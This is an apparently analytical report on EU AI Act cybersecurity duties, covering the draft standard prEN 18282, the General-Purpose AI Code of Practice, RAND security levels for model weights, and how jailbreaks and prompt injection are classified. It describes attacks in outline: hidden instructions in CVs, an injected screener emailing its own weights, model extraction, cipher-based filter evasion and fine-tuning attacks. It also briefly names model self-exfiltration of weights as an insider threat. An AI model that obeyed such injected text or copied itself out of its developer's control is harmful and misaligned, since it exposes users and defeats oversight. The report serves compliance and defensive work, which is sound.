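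EN 18286 describes the procedures a company needs for complying with the Act, such as managing changes to its product and reporting serious incidents, and gives a presumption of conformity with Article 17. According to CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), its draft entered enquiry on 30 October 2025, about thirteen months before Arthur Cox reported the citation. As a rough guide, the same pace would put the cybersecurity standard's citation around June 2027, six months before Article 15 begins to apply to the CV screener. It could well take longer, because there is much less agreement on how to secure a language model than on quality management, where companies have used standards such as ISO 9001 for decades.

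A vendor that wants guidance sooner could use a different European standard, ETSI EN 304 223. It was published by ETSI, a telecommunications standards institute separate from CEN and CENELEC. Help Net Security's *A new European standard outlines security requirements for AI* (2026) describes the standard's 13 principles, which run from secure design to the end of a system's life and address indirect prompt injection and data poisoning. Following the standard may help a vendor show that it took security seriously, but creates no presumption of conformity with Article 15.

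### The method, from circumstances to documentation

Clauses 5 to 12 of CEN-CENELEC's draft set out a sequence of steps for the vendor, starting with the product's circumstances and its assets, meaning the things worth protecting. The draft defines circumstances as short-term conditions that create or shape a risk, and the environment as the long-term physical, digital and organisational setting. For the CV screener, the environment includes the vendor's computers and the connection to the employer's personnel database. A relevant circumstance might be a week in which 10,000 applications arrive and no recruiter has time to check the rankings.

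The vendor then identifies vulnerabilities and threats. A vulnerability is a weakness in the system, such as a language model's inability to tell instructions from content reliably. A threat is something that could exploit it, such as an applicant who hides an instruction in a CV. The draft has a separate clause for each, and both clauses include a part on linking vulnerabilities, threats and protective measures. These links help the vendor decide where to focus its effort. For example, the language model's weakness matters less if the screener reads only forms that the employer's own staff have typed in.

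Next, the vendor decides which risks are relevant. The draft defines a cybersecurity risk as a combination of how large a loss or disruption would be and how probable the incident is. A simple way to combine them is to multiply:

expected harm = probability of the incident × size of the harm

The published definition leaves open how to combine probability and size. If one CV in 200 contains hidden text, and the text works one time in ten, then 50 of 10,000 applications contain it and about five candidates rise unfairly. The vendor can estimate that easily, but it also has to consider a rival copying the whole product, which might happen once in ten years. It's hard to say how many unfair rankings that equals.

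A note to the draft's definition connects cybersecurity risk with "harm to an organization", which would include the vendor losing a trade secret. But the draft has no risk management system of its own. Its results feed into the vendor's overall risk management process, which is the subject of a companion draft, prEN 18228. CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026) limits that process to risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and expressly excludes risks faced by organisations. A vendor might therefore record the theft of its model as a cybersecurity risk under the first draft but have nowhere to record the commercial loss under the second.

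After choosing and installing its measures, the vendor tests them. Clause 11 has separate headings for poisoning, adversarial inputs, attacks on confidentiality, exploitation of the model or algorithm, and red-team testing, in which testers act as attackers. It also covers the events in a product's life that trigger tests. Replacing the screener's language model would be an obvious example.

One heading covers what the attacker is assumed to know. A tester with a copy of the model's weights can calculate which small change to a CV will alter its score, whereas an outsider has to find one by trial and error. If the vendor built the screener on a model anyone can download, it would be sensible to assume attackers have the weights too.

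In the last step, the vendor documents the circumstances, vulnerabilities, threats, risks, measures and test results, and adds the relevant information to the instructions for use. An authority later investigating a manipulated ranking could then check whether the vendor had foreseen the manipulation and why it considered its defences sufficient.

### Five attacks and five kinds of measure

Clause 10, on measures, arranges the last sentence of Article 15(5) as a grid. The rows are the attacks the Act lists, and the columns are the verbs it uses for the vendor's response. The numbers refer to the draft's sub-clauses.

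| Attack | Prevent | Detect | Respond | Resolve | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning | 10.1.1 | 10.1.2 | 10.1.3 | 10.1.4 | 10.1.5 |
| Model poisoning | 10.2.1 | 10.2.2 | 10.2.3 | 10.2.4 | 10.2.5 |
| Adversarial attacks or model evasion | 10.3.2 | 10.3.3 | 10.3.4 | 10.3.5 | 10.3.6 |
| Confidentiality attacks | 10.4.1 | 10.4.2 | 10.4.3 | 10.4.4 | 10.4.5 |
| Model flaws | 10.5.1 | 10.5.2 | 10.5.3 | 10.5.4 | 10.5.5 |
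| Threats to generative AI models | 10.6, not divided | – | – | – | – |

The draft partly explains how the five verbs differ. To "detect" is to identify an attack or attempted attack, for example by monitoring unusual behaviour. A "control", which may be technical or organisational, limits or contains the consequences of an attack over time so that the system can keep operating at an acceptable level of risk. The draft's scope includes organisational solutions generally, which Article 15(5) does not mention, but the annex that recommends organisational controls is only advisory.

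Model extraction, for example, belongs in the grid's row for confidentiality attacks. To prevent it, the vendor might show recruiters a ranked list without exact scores, because exact scores would make the model easier to copy. It might also limit each customer to 500 CVs a day, so a rival that needs 100,000 answers would have to wait 200 days. With 20 accounts, however, the rival would need only ten days, so the vendor also has to detect the attack. It could look for accounts that upload CVs of invented people, or for several accounts whose CVs differ in only one detail.

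If the vendor finds such accounts, it might respond by suspending them and saving their query records. To resolve the problem, it could find out why nobody had noticed that the accounts belonged together and change the registration process. Control is harder because the vendor can't take back answers it has already given. But it might have built harmless oddities into the scores beforehand, so that it can recognise a copy that comes onto the market.

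The vendor could test all this by trying to copy its own product and measuring how often the copy agrees with it:

agreement = CVs on which copy and original agree ÷ all CVs tested

The rate at which a copy agrees with the original model can mislead in the same way as overall accuracy. If the screener rejects 95% of applicants, a worthless copy that rejects everybody agrees with it 95% of the time, which could be mistaken for a successful theft. The vendor would learn more from checking how many of the candidates accepted by the screener the copy also accepts. Clause 11 includes a part on acceptance criteria, and its value will depend on whether those criteria prevent a vendor from choosing a measurement that hides the problem.

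The draft covers generative models, including the large language models in products like the screener, in one short clause at the end of the grid. In the contents list of DIN's German edition, that clause and the next begin on the same page, so it takes up less than a page in a document of more than 50. This seems very little, given how many vendors now build products on such models. The rest of clause 10 is still relevant to them, since data poisoning and extraction can also affect language models. But attacks that use language do not fit well into rows that the legislators drew up before these products became common.

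The draft's definitions can overlap. The draft defines indirect prompt injection as instructions that an attacker embeds in data the system later processes, such as hidden white text in a CV. The same text could also count as an adversarial example, which the draft defines as a small change to an input that leads to significantly different and unwanted behaviour. The text fits that definition better than the Act's description, which requires the model "to make a mistake". It might also count as data poisoning. The Act uses that term for manipulated training data, but the draft extends it to data used while the system is running, including documents it retrieves. A vendor could therefore place one line of white text in three parts of clause 10. That matters little if the vendor installs sensible defences under any of them, but it could be a problem if each part leads to different measures.

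The draft also does not settle whether a paying user who jailbreaks the product is an attacker. Its definition of direct prompt injection covers anyone who types in crafted instructions to make the system act against its intended use, which includes a recruiter who tricks the screener into sorting candidates by age. But its general definition of cybersecurity, taken from recital 76, refers to "malicious third parties", and its introduction refers to unauthorised ones. The introduction also tells vendors to take foreseeable misuse into account. A careful vendor would test for misuse by the recruiter, although the definitions give some support for leaving it out.

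### Conventional cybersecurity is outside the scope

The draft's introduction says that conventional cybersecurity requirements for the infrastructure behind an AI system "remain applicable but are outside the scope of this document". DIN's summary includes the same limit. The drafters define conventional cybersecurity as cybersecurity that is not specific to AI.

Many standards make up for a narrow scope with normative references, which require the reader to follow other standards as well. The draft has none, and its annex of related standards is only informative. A vendor could therefore follow the draft by applying every clause on poisoning and extraction, even if it left an easily guessed password on its server. That vendor would probably still have broken Article 15 itself, because the article's general duty on attacks also covers weaknesses that are not peculiar to AI.

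This limit implies that prEN 18282 largely excludes the theft of the screener's weights from a hacked server, although this is an inference that the public part of the draft does not state. Breaking in through a stolen password or an unpatched program is not specific to AI. The draft's definition of confidentiality attacks supports this reading. Its examples are model extraction, membership inference and model inversion (reconstructing training data from a model), and a note adds that such attacks "exploit observable system outputs, responses, or interfaces". An intruder who copies the weights from a disk does not need the screener to respond to anything.

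The draft's definitions are broad enough to describe weight theft, but they don't extend its scope. Its definition of an attack includes attempts to steal an asset, and its definition of a cybersecurity incident includes any event that compromises the confidentiality of an AI system or its assets. The main text on confidentiality attacks also mentions extracting model parameters, which are the weights, and a lawyer might argue that a server's login page is an interface. Still, it would be strange to read the definitions as bringing back into scope what the introduction expressly leaves out.

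The draft's Annex D, a list of AI-specific assets, might add to these arguments. It is normative, meaning that it forms part of the requirements. The free sample shows only its title, but such a list would probably include a model's weights. The vendor would then have to record the weights as an asset to protect and consider how the listed attacks could expose them. Listing the weights would not by itself require the vendor to encrypt its disks or check who can log in to its servers, because clause 10 arranges its measures by type of attack, and a break-in is not one of the types.

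The draft would partly cover some thefts of model weights. Suppose the screener can open files and send emails, and the vendor has carelessly given it access to the folder that holds the screener's own weights. An applicant hides an instruction in a CV, and the screener emails the weights to the applicant. This is weight theft, but it starts with a prompt injection, which the draft addresses. A vendor that followed the draft ought to notice this danger when it lists the system's assets and connections.

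The exclusion is understandable, because good standards for securing servers and networks already exist and rewriting them would have put JTC 21 further behind schedule. Standards under the Cyber Resilience Act may fill part of the gap. The first of them appeared on 18 November 2026, as the European Commission's *First European standard published to support the Cyber Resilience Act* announced.

But the exclusion limits what a vendor gains from following the draft. Even after the EU cites the standard in the Official Journal, the vendor will have to show in some other way that its passwords, servers and networks meet Article 15.

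Annex ZA, which matches the parts of the standard to the requirements of the Act, should show how far the presumption of conformity is meant to go, but its contents are not in the free sample either. The introduction mentions only Article 15(5), so the standard should give no presumption for the accuracy and robustness duties in the rest of the article. If the annex listed all of Article 15(5) as covered, it would overstate what the draft covers, and the Commission could respond by citing the standard with a restriction.

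### How much security the draft promises

The drafters state that nobody can eliminate all cybersecurity risks and that their measures do not guarantee protection against every attack. They aim for an appropriate level of resilience, based on evidence and the state of the art. This is consistent with the reading of Article 15(5) under which a successful attack does not always mean the article was breached.

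The Joint Research Centre, the Commission's in-house research service, had reached a similar view in 2023. *Cybersecurity of Artificial Intelligence in the AI Act*, its analysis of the cybersecurity requirement in the proposed Act, concluded that the state of the art for securing AI models had limits, and that some technologies were not ready for high-risk uses unless the provider dealt with their weaknesses in other ways. Since the requirement applies to the whole system, a provider could sometimes compensate for a vulnerable model with protection around it, as the CV screener's vendor does by removing hidden text from uploads.

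The Joint Research Centre also recommended combining established cybersecurity practice with controls specific to AI, but prEN 18282 provides only the AI-specific controls.

The draft also lets vendors use an alternative when a technique is not "reasonably attainable", if they can justify the choice in their technical documentation. This exception is useful because a small vendor that accesses its language model over the internet cannot retrain it to resist adversarial inputs, and a rule requiring retraining would exclude such vendors. But a vendor could also choose the cheapest measure and then write a justification for it. Vendors of recruitment software normally carry out the conformity assessment themselves, so an outsider may not read that justification until something has gone wrong.

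According to its scope, the draft provides "objective criteria" for deciding whether a measure achieves its goal. How much freedom vendors have will depend on these criteria. If they include firm thresholds, such as a maximum share of hidden instructions that may succeed in a test, an authority could compare the vendor's results with them. If the vendor sets the thresholds itself, two screeners with very different defences could both conform to the standard. The companion draft on risk management takes this more permissive approach, requiring providers to establish objective criteria for acceptable risk without specifying how much risk is acceptable.

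## How must providers protect the weights of the most capable models?

Stealing a model's weights usually involves passwords, servers and employees, the conventional side of cybersecurity that prEN 18282 leaves out. Article 55(1)(d) of the AI Act addresses this for the most capable models by requiring providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to ensure "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure.

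RAND (2024), an American research organisation, explained in *Securing AI Model Weights* why the weights need more protection than other parts of a model. Training a frontier model takes vast amounts of data and computing power, and RAND cited reported costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Thieves who have the weights can skip the training. They need only computers to run the model and a description of its architecture, which they might work out from the weights. RAND put the running cost at less than half a cent per thousand tokens. It also knew of at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly.

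### What counts as adequate

The Act does not define the "adequate" protection that Article 55 requires, and Article 55 does not list attacks as Article 15(5) does. But Article 55 covers weight theft more clearly than Article 15(5), because its duty does not depend on an attacker changing how a system behaves, and recital 115 names model theft.

The physical infrastructure includes the servers that hold the weights and the buildings that house them. Many model providers rent servers from cloud companies but are still responsible for protecting this infrastructure, so they presumably need contracts that let them check who can enter the data centre.

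Until a harmonised standard is available, a developer can show that it complies by following the Code of Practice. The European Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have confirmed that the Code is adequate for this purpose, according to the Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. The Commission promises signatories less paperwork and more legal certainty than other developers. However, the safety and security chapter of *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, states that following the Code is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance. The AI Office could therefore find that a signatory followed the Code but still protected its model inadequately.

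A standard for models may be a long way off. The request that led to prEN 18282 concerned high-risk systems, and the Commission's page on the Code mentions no standard for models. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, called the Code's safety and security chapter the clearest account so far of how the EU expects developers to test and secure their most advanced models.

Commitment 6 of the chapter, which implements Article 55(1)(d), requires signatories to protect their models and physical infrastructure well enough that the systemic risks from unauthorised release, unauthorised access and theft are acceptable. Systemic risks are large-scale dangers, such as helping somebody build a biological weapon. They do not include the developer's loss of a trade secret, so under the Code the harm of a theft depends on what the thief could do with the model.

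Commitment 6 applies throughout the model's lifecycle. Under Commission guidelines, the lifecycle begins with the large pre-training run, the first and longest stage of training. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, quotes these guidelines in a note to a model safety policy. A developer must therefore protect the weights months before the model is ready to sell. The commitment ends when the developer publishes the weights for download or securely deletes them. A developer that retires a model but keeps a backup must still protect the backup.

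### The Security Goal

Measure 6.1 requires each signatory to define a Security Goal, a statement of which attackers its security measures are meant to stop. The goal must cover at least "non-state external threats", "insider threats" and "other expected threat actors", because the Code introduces them with "including", which its glossary defines as marking a minimum.

The glossary describes the outside attacker as a non-state group roughly comparable to ten experienced cybersecurity professionals who spend several months and up to EUR 1 million on the operation. The group already has major infrastructure for cyberattacks but no prior access to the developer. A large ransomware gang would fit this description.

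Insiders include disgruntled employees, senior managers, industrial spies who get themselves hired, and AI models. The glossary mentions "model self-exfiltration", in which a model copies its own weights out of the developer's servers. Accidental leaks also count as insider threats, for example when an engineer uploads the weights to the wrong folder.

The Code's description of the outside attacker comes almost word for word from RAND's report, which sorts attackers into five classes of "operational capacity", OC1 to OC5. For each class, RAND defines the security level, SL1 to SL5, needed to withstand it. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a later RAND report about protecting developers' know-how, reprints the definitions. The last column of the table compares them with the Code.

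| Class of attacker | People | Time | Budget up to | Security level | Must the Security Goal include them? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1: amateurs | 1 | Days | $1,000 | SL1 | Yes |
| OC2: professional opportunists | 1 | Weeks | $10,000 | SL2 | Yes |
| OC3: crime syndicates and insiders | 10 | Months | $1 million | SL3 | Yes |
| OC4: standard operations by leading state-backed groups | 100 | A year | $10 million | SL4 | Only if expected |
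| OC5: top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 | Years | $1 billion | SL5 | Only if expected |

The figures describe outside attackers. RAND puts insiders in OC3 although they have far less money, because defending against them takes a similar investment.

The third draft of the Code, from March 2025, required security that met at least RAND's SL3 or an equivalent, and mentioned SL4 and SL5 as higher goals. The final version describes the attacker instead of citing the level, and names RAND's report only as an example of relevant guidance. The required protection against outsiders changes little, because SL3 also assumes an attacker with ten professionals and a million euros. But the final version drops the reference to SL4 and SL5, which was the clearest sign that developers should eventually prepare for attacks by states.

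The limits of RAND's levels were also a reason not to write them into the Code. RAND lists security measures for each level but warns that the lists are neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime. It based them largely on interviews with 32 experts, who sometimes disagreed.

A Security Goal says whom the developer wants to stop, but not how reliably. RAND defines SL3 as security that can "likely" thwart an OC3 attacker, and its estimates of how feasible an attack is refer to a single operation. It points out that one success becomes more probable when many groups try. If the attempts are independent and each has the same chance of success, then:

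probability of at least one theft = 1 − (1 − chance per attempt)^number of attempts

If each of 20 independent attempts to steal the weights has a 5% chance of success, the probability that at least one succeeds is about 64%. A developer could therefore stop almost every attacker covered by its Security Goal and still lose the weights. The Code requires the remaining risk to be acceptable under criteria that each signatory writes for itself, but it does not set a maximum probability of theft.

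### Does the Code require protection against states?

The Code does not name states among the attackers that every Security Goal must cover. Its only detailed description of an outside attacker is expressly limited to non-state groups. The drafters knew RAND's two higher classes of attacker, so they presumably left them out of the minimum on purpose. Protection against them is also expensive. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect measures at the two highest levels to reshape how an organisation works, and think some may be impossible without government help. They are discussing how to protect know-how, which is harder to contain than weights, but stronger vetting and isolated facilities would be a burden in either case. The Code also says measures should be proportionate to the risk.

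But a signatory must also include any other attacker it expects and take into account its models' current and expected capabilities. A developer whose model could help design weapons or break into power grids would struggle to argue that no intelligence service would be interested. According to the definition of OC4, the leading cyber powers can each carry out more than 100 operations of that size a year. RAND's experts also judged that eight ways of stealing weights were infeasible for the three lower classes of attacker but feasible for at least one of the two higher classes. A developer that prepares only for criminals may therefore have no defence against some of the methods a state would use.

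The better reading seems to be that signatories must protect against state attackers when they have good reason to expect them, as the developers of the most capable models do. But each signatory judges for itself whether it has good reason. If it leaves states out of its Security Goal, the AI Office has to argue about what the company should have expected, which is harder than showing that it lacks SL4 protections.

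### The measures in Appendix 4

Measure 6.2 requires signatories to take appropriate measures to meet the Security Goal, including those in Appendix 4. Each entry in the appendix pairs an objective with a measure for achieving it. For example, the measure for reducing malware infections is a policy on removable media such as USB sticks. USB hardware is still a risk. RAND mentions a $180 USB cable that gives an attacker full remote control of a device.

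The first group of measures is general IT security, of the kind also standard in industries such as banking. Signatories must use strong passwords and multi-factor authentication, filter suspicious emails, install software updates and keep guests off the work network. They must also adopt a "zero trust" architecture, in which users and devices have to prove their identity even when already inside the company's network.

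The second group protects the stored weights. The developer must keep a register of every device and location that holds a copy, and receive an alert if someone copies the weights to a device it doesn't manage. It must encrypt the weights in storage and in transit, with at least 256-bit security, and keep the keys on a dedicated security chip. It may decrypt the weights only for legitimate use, and only into memory that loses its contents when the power goes off. The Code also calls for confidential computing "as appropriate". This technique runs the model in a sealed-off area of the processor, so even someone who controls the rest of the server can't read the weights.

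These measures apply to "unreleased" parameters. A model's weights are unreleased if customers can't download them, even if the model is on the market and customers can use it over the internet.

The third group concerns interfaces, the software through which employees and programs reach the weights. The developer must authorise each person and program individually, review these permissions at least every six months and have the interface code checked for weaknesses. It must also harden the interfaces against theft, for instance by limiting how much data can leave through them. Such limits are effective because frontier models are so large:

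time to copy the weights = size of the weights ÷ permitted output rate

A thief could copy two terabytes of weights in about 33 minutes at one gigabyte per second. At one megabyte per second, the same theft would take 23 days, and the security team would have a much better chance of noticing.

Output limits may also slow model extraction. RAND counts extraction among the ways of stealing weights, but Appendix 4 has no measure specifically against it. A rival needs far less data to imitate a model than to copy it, so a limit that prevents copying may still allow imitation.

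To guard against insiders, the developer must run background checks on employees and contractors who could get access to the weights, and train staff to recognise and report suspicious behaviour. It must also run the model in a sandbox, an environment isolated from other systems, to stop the model from copying itself. Finally, it must check training data for signs of tampering, as a defence against data poisoning. The Code places data poisoning under sabotage by insiders, whereas Article 15(5) and prEN 18282 treat it as an attack specific to AI.

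The last group of measures tests whether the others work. The developer must have a security team that monitors all networks and devices for suspicious activity and responds to break-ins. It must also hire people to attack its defences, pay outsiders who find security holes, and test the integrity of its own staff from time to time. Regular reviews by an independent firm are compulsory only if the developer lacks the expertise itself. It is odd that the developer decides whether it has that expertise, since a company with a weak security team may not notice what it lacks.

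Appendix 4 does not correspond to any single RAND level. The next table shows where RAND first lists some of the same measures.

| Measure in Appendix 4 | RAND's first level with this measure |
|---|---|
| Multi-factor authentication | SL1 |
| Separate guest network | SL2 |
| Payments for finding security holes | SL2 |
| 802.1x authentication, which checks devices before they join a network | SL3 |
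| Programme against insider threats | SL3 |
| Confidential computing | SL4 |

Appendix 4 goes beyond SL3 on confidential computing, but it omits several measures that RAND considers necessary for SL3. RAND calls for two independent layers of security, so that one mistake does not expose the weights, and for decoys that reveal an intruder. It also expects suppliers to be as secure as the developer. Appendix 4 has no entry on suppliers, although an attacker could get in through a contractor's software as easily as by attacking the developer directly.

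The list is a minimum, so a signatory must go beyond it where these gaps would keep it from meeting the Security Goal. A developer that has every measure in Appendix 4 still breaches Commitment 6 if a gang of ten could get in through a supplier.

### Alternatives and the Model Report

A signatory may replace any measure in Appendix 4 with another that achieves the same objective. For example, a developer could give its staff computers without USB ports instead of writing a policy on USB sticks. The Code mentions a company's organisation and digital infrastructure as possible reasons for choosing an alternative.

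This is stricter than the exception in prEN 18282 for techniques that are not "reasonably attainable". A signatory of the Code doesn't need a special reason to depart from a measure, but its alternative must work equally well. For instance, a developer may skip background checks because of their cost, but it must still protect the weights from people who take a job in order to steal them.

The Code also allows developers to introduce measures in stages as a model becomes more capable. A small early version may need less protection than the finished model. This is sensible, but it requires the developer to predict when the next stage will begin, and models sometimes turn out more capable than expected.

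The developer must explain its choices in a Model Report, which it sends to the AI Office by the time it puts the model on the market. The entry on security contains four things:

- the Security Goal
- all the security measures
- an explanation of how the measures meet the goal, including how far they follow international standards or guidance such as RAND's report
- a justification for each alternative to a measure in Appendix 4

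The report must also include any available reviews by independent security firms, as far as confidentiality permits. A signatory may redact passages only if national security laws require it. The AI Office can therefore see which attackers each signatory has prepared for and compare signatories with one another. The public sees much less, because signatories publish a summary only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk, and they remove details that would help an attacker.

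The AI Office may not learn how a signatory protects a model's weights until three weeks after the model goes on the market. If the Office considers that the signatory is acting in good faith, the signatory may deliver the full report up to 15 business days late, provided it sends an interim report without delay. The interim report must justify the decision to proceed, but need not include the entry on security.

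### What a developer's promise might look like

Signatories must also write a Safety and Security Framework, a general policy for all their models. Among other things, it describes which security measures the company would need at each level of risk. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) shows what an imaginary developer's policy might look like. The draft is based mainly on the Code, but METR warns that it may not fully comply.

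The template names thresholds at which the developer must have SL3 security. For hacking, a model reaches the threshold if it can solve, half the time, problems that would take a typical human expert eight hours. For biology and chemistry, it reaches the threshold if it can give expert guidance that makes a non-expert significantly more likely to be able to develop, acquire or use a weapon capable of killing more than 100 people. METR noted that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had already treated Claude Opus 4, ChatGPT Agent and Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, respectively, as possibly having reached an equivalent biological threshold, and had introduced corresponding protections. All three companies have signed the Code.

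The template requires SL3 before the company develops a model that reaches a threshold, not merely before release. This timing matters because a thief could take the weights as soon as training produces them.

A promise of SL3 adds little to what Measure 6.1 already requires. The Code's minimum is to protect against attackers roughly equivalent to OC3, and it applies to every model under Commitment 6, whether or not the model can hack or help build weapons. A developer that promises SL3 only for its most dangerous models may be promising less than the Code requires for the others. A commitment to SL4 or SL5, with a date or a capability that triggers it, would distinguish one signatory's framework from another.

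In one of the template's example scenarios, a "top state cyberattacker" steals a model and uses it to speed up AI research for malicious purposes. SL3 is not meant to stop such an attacker. For models that are good at AI research, the template specifies SL3 "or higher" and leaves the choice to the developer. In the November 2025 version, METR says it does not believe the framework reduces risks to acceptable levels.

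### The exemption for models behind an open one

Commitment 6 exempts a systemic-risk model if its capabilities are "inferior" to those of at least one model whose weights anyone can download. The reasoning is that a criminal gains little by stealing a model when a better one is available for free.

This exemption could end a model's protection quickly. Suppose that the best downloadable models trail the best closed ones by about four months. Then:

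months under Commitment 6 after release = 4 − months by which the model trails the best closed model

A developer that releases the world's most capable model on 1 March would become exempt from Commitment 6 around 1 July. If the model stayed on sale for a year, the commitment would apply for only a third of that time. A model three months behind the frontier on release would be covered for one month, and one five months behind would be exempt from the first day. As more models pass the fixed threshold of 10^25 operations, a growing share of systemic-risk models may never come under Commitment 6 after release.

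The calculation treats capability as a single quantity, but a model can be strong in one field and weak in another. Suppose a closed model scores 70 in biology and 40 in hacking, and an open model scores 60 and 80. The closed model is inferior on average, but somebody who wants to make a pathogen would still want to steal it. The Code does not specify whether "inferior" refers to the average, to every capability or only to dangerous ones. Samwald and colleagues say that comparisons between models refer to single versions, so a developer can't treat its whole product family as one model. This leaves open which version of the open model to use, and whether to test it with tools such as a web browser.

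The Code is more precise elsewhere, allowing lighter checks for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one and requiring the new model to score no higher, within a negligible margin, on every relevant benchmark. It could have applied a similar test to the exemption. The Code also says that signatories should interpret its commitments in light of their purpose, which is to assess and reduce systemic risks. On that basis, a model should be exempt only if an open model is better at everything that could cause systemic harm. In the example, the closed model would remain under Commitment 6 because of its score in biology.

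Even a model that is inferior in every respect can be worth stealing, which the exemption does not take into account. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that access to weights can reveal some of the techniques used to build a model, so a rival laboratory might learn from last year's model how to build a better one next year.

The exemption applies only to Commitment 6. Article 55(1)(d) has no exception for models that an open model has surpassed, and the Code cannot change the Act. A developer must still provide adequate protection for as long as the model falls under Article 55, but it can no longer show this by pointing to Appendix 4 alone. Adequate protection may well require less than before, since theft would do less harm. But a developer that stopped encrypting its weights as soon as a better open model appeared might be breaking the law even though it complied with the Code.

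The same applies to developers that publish their own weights. They have nothing left to keep secret, and the Code's security commitment (Commitment 6) ends on publication. However, an attacker could break into the download server and replace the official files with a corrupted version that thousands of companies then build into their products. Article 55(1)(d) arguably still requires developers to protect the model against this.

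## Where does the Code put jailbreaks and prompt injection?

The Code of Practice treats jailbreaks as a safety issue, although the AI Act mentions them when explaining the cybersecurity duty. The Code puts resistance to jailbreaks under Commitment 5, on safety mitigations, and the protection of model weights under Commitment 6, on security mitigations. Its safety and security chapter never mentions prompt injection.

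The Act's explanation is in recital 115, which says that protection against malicious use or attacks should "duly consider" accidental leakage, unauthorised releases, "circumvention of safety measures", cyberattacks, unauthorised access and model theft (European Commission, *Recital 115*). Nolte and colleagues take "circumvention of safety measures" to mean jailbreaking. This is the more natural reading, though "safety measures" could conceivably mean a company's internal controls.

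The remedies in recital 115 suit theft better than jailbreaks. The recital suggests securing weights, algorithms, servers and data sets, for instance through cybersecurity policies and physical access controls. Physical access controls don't stop a customer from jailbreaking the model by asking for weapons instructions in the form of a poem. But the recital also mentions "adequate technical and established solutions", which could include a filter on the model's answers.

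### How the Code divides the recital's list

| Item in recital 115 | Place in the Code |
|---|---|
| Accidental model leakage | Commitment 6, as an insider threat |
| Unauthorised releases | Commitment 6, by name |
| Circumvention of safety measures | Commitment 5 |
| Cyberattacks | Commitment 6, through the measures in Appendix 4 |
| Unauthorised access | Commitment 6, by name |
| Model theft | Commitment 6, by name |

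Samwald and colleagues give the legal basis of each commitment under its heading. Commitment 6 cites recitals 114 and 115, but Commitment 5 cites only recital 114, which calls for "adversarial testing of models" (Mishcon de Reya, *Recital 114*). The drafters therefore seem to have linked jailbreaks to the duties in Article 55(1)(a) and (b) to test models and reduce systemic risks, rather than to the cybersecurity duty in Article 55(1)(d).

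Nolte and colleagues, who wrote before the final Code appeared, place jailbreaks under Article 55(1)(d), the cybersecurity duty. They also infer that "cyberattacks" against models include the AI-specific attacks listed in Article 15. Recital 115 supports their view of jailbreaks, but it isn't binding. They also point out that Article 55 has no robustness duty like the one for high-risk systems. Anyone who regards jailbreaks as a robustness problem therefore has to place them under risk mitigation or cybersecurity.

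Where the Code puts jailbreaks and prompt injection makes little difference to a signatory that follows the whole chapter, since the European Commission accepts the chapter as a way to comply with all of Article 55. It matters more for a developer that hasn't signed the Code. If that developer offered only encrypted disks and background checks as proof of its cybersecurity, the AI Office could cite recital 115 and ask about jailbreaks.

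### What Measure 5.1 requires

Commitment 5 has only one measure, Measure 5.1, which requires appropriate safety mitigations that are "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure", giving fine-tuning attacks and jailbreaking as examples. In a fine-tuning attack, someone trains the model further, for instance on dangerous questions paired with helpful answers, to undo its safety training. The attacker needs either the weights or a service that lets customers fine-tune the model.

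The measure lists eight kinds of mitigation as examples. A developer worried about biological weapons could remove certain material from the training data, train the model to refuse dangerous requests, filter questions and answers, and give vetted laboratories access to the model before anyone else. The other four are tools that help other companies reduce risks, quantitative safety guarantees, techniques for making groups of AI agents safer, and emerging methods such as making a model's reasoning easier to inspect.

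Developers must consider their release strategy, because some mitigations work only while the developer runs the model. A filter on the developer's server checks every question a customer sends, but somebody who downloads the weights can run the model without the filter and train the model to stop refusing. For an open model, removing dangerous material from the training data may be more useful, since the attacker would have to supply the missing knowledge.

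Unlike Commitment 6, Commitment 5 still applies after a developer publishes a model's weights, and it has no exemption for models less capable than an open-weight one. The published model's safety mitigations must be robust enough against fine-tuning. If none of the mitigations the developer tries is robust enough, and the model would pose unacceptable systemic risks without them, the Code doesn't allow the release.

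### Testing the mitigations under attack

Appendix 3.3 requires developers to test how well their safety mitigations work, including under fine-tuning attacks and jailbreaking. The more a developer relies on the mitigations, the more thorough the tests must be. For example, a model that isn't capable of helping to build a weapon needs few tests of its refusals, but many tests are needed if the model could help and is acceptable only because a filter blocks its answers.

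The developer must consider whether the mitigations work as planned, how far people have circumvented them, and how likely their effectiveness is to change. Ordinary test results can be misleading here. Suppose the model refuses 95% of dangerous requests, and the output filter catches 90% of the dangerous answers that remain:

share that gets through = (1 − 0.95) × (1 − 0.90) = 0.5%

An attacker, however, will send unusual requests, and might find that the model answers when asked to reply in a simple cipher that the filter can't read. Anyone who knows this trick can then get almost every request past both layers. The developer learns about it only if testers actively look for such tricks.

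Testers must be at least as good at getting dangerous help out of the model as the people likely to misuse it. Under the Code, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations, and where appropriate, testers should have access to the version of the model with the fewest safety mitigations. Independent evaluators must also test the model, unless it is about as safe as an earlier one or the developer has looked for qualified evaluators and found none. Independent reviews of the security around the weights are compulsory only if the developer lacks the expertise, so the Code requires more outside scrutiny of jailbreak resistance than of protection against theft.

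After release, developers must normally give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the model. Developers must not sue them or block their accounts for testing the model or publishing the results, as long as the evaluators follow rules such as not deliberately disrupting the service. A developer can ask them to delay publication, but usually for no more than 30 business days.

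### An open standard and a checklist

| | Commitment 5: safety | Commitment 6: security |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker | No minimum | Insiders, and outsiders comparable to ten professionals with up to EUR 1 million |
| Measures | Eight examples | Appendix 4, or alternatives that achieve the same objectives |
| Test of success | "Sufficiently robust" | Meets the Security Goal |
| Exemption for models behind an open one | No | Yes |
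| After publication of the weights | Continues | Ends |

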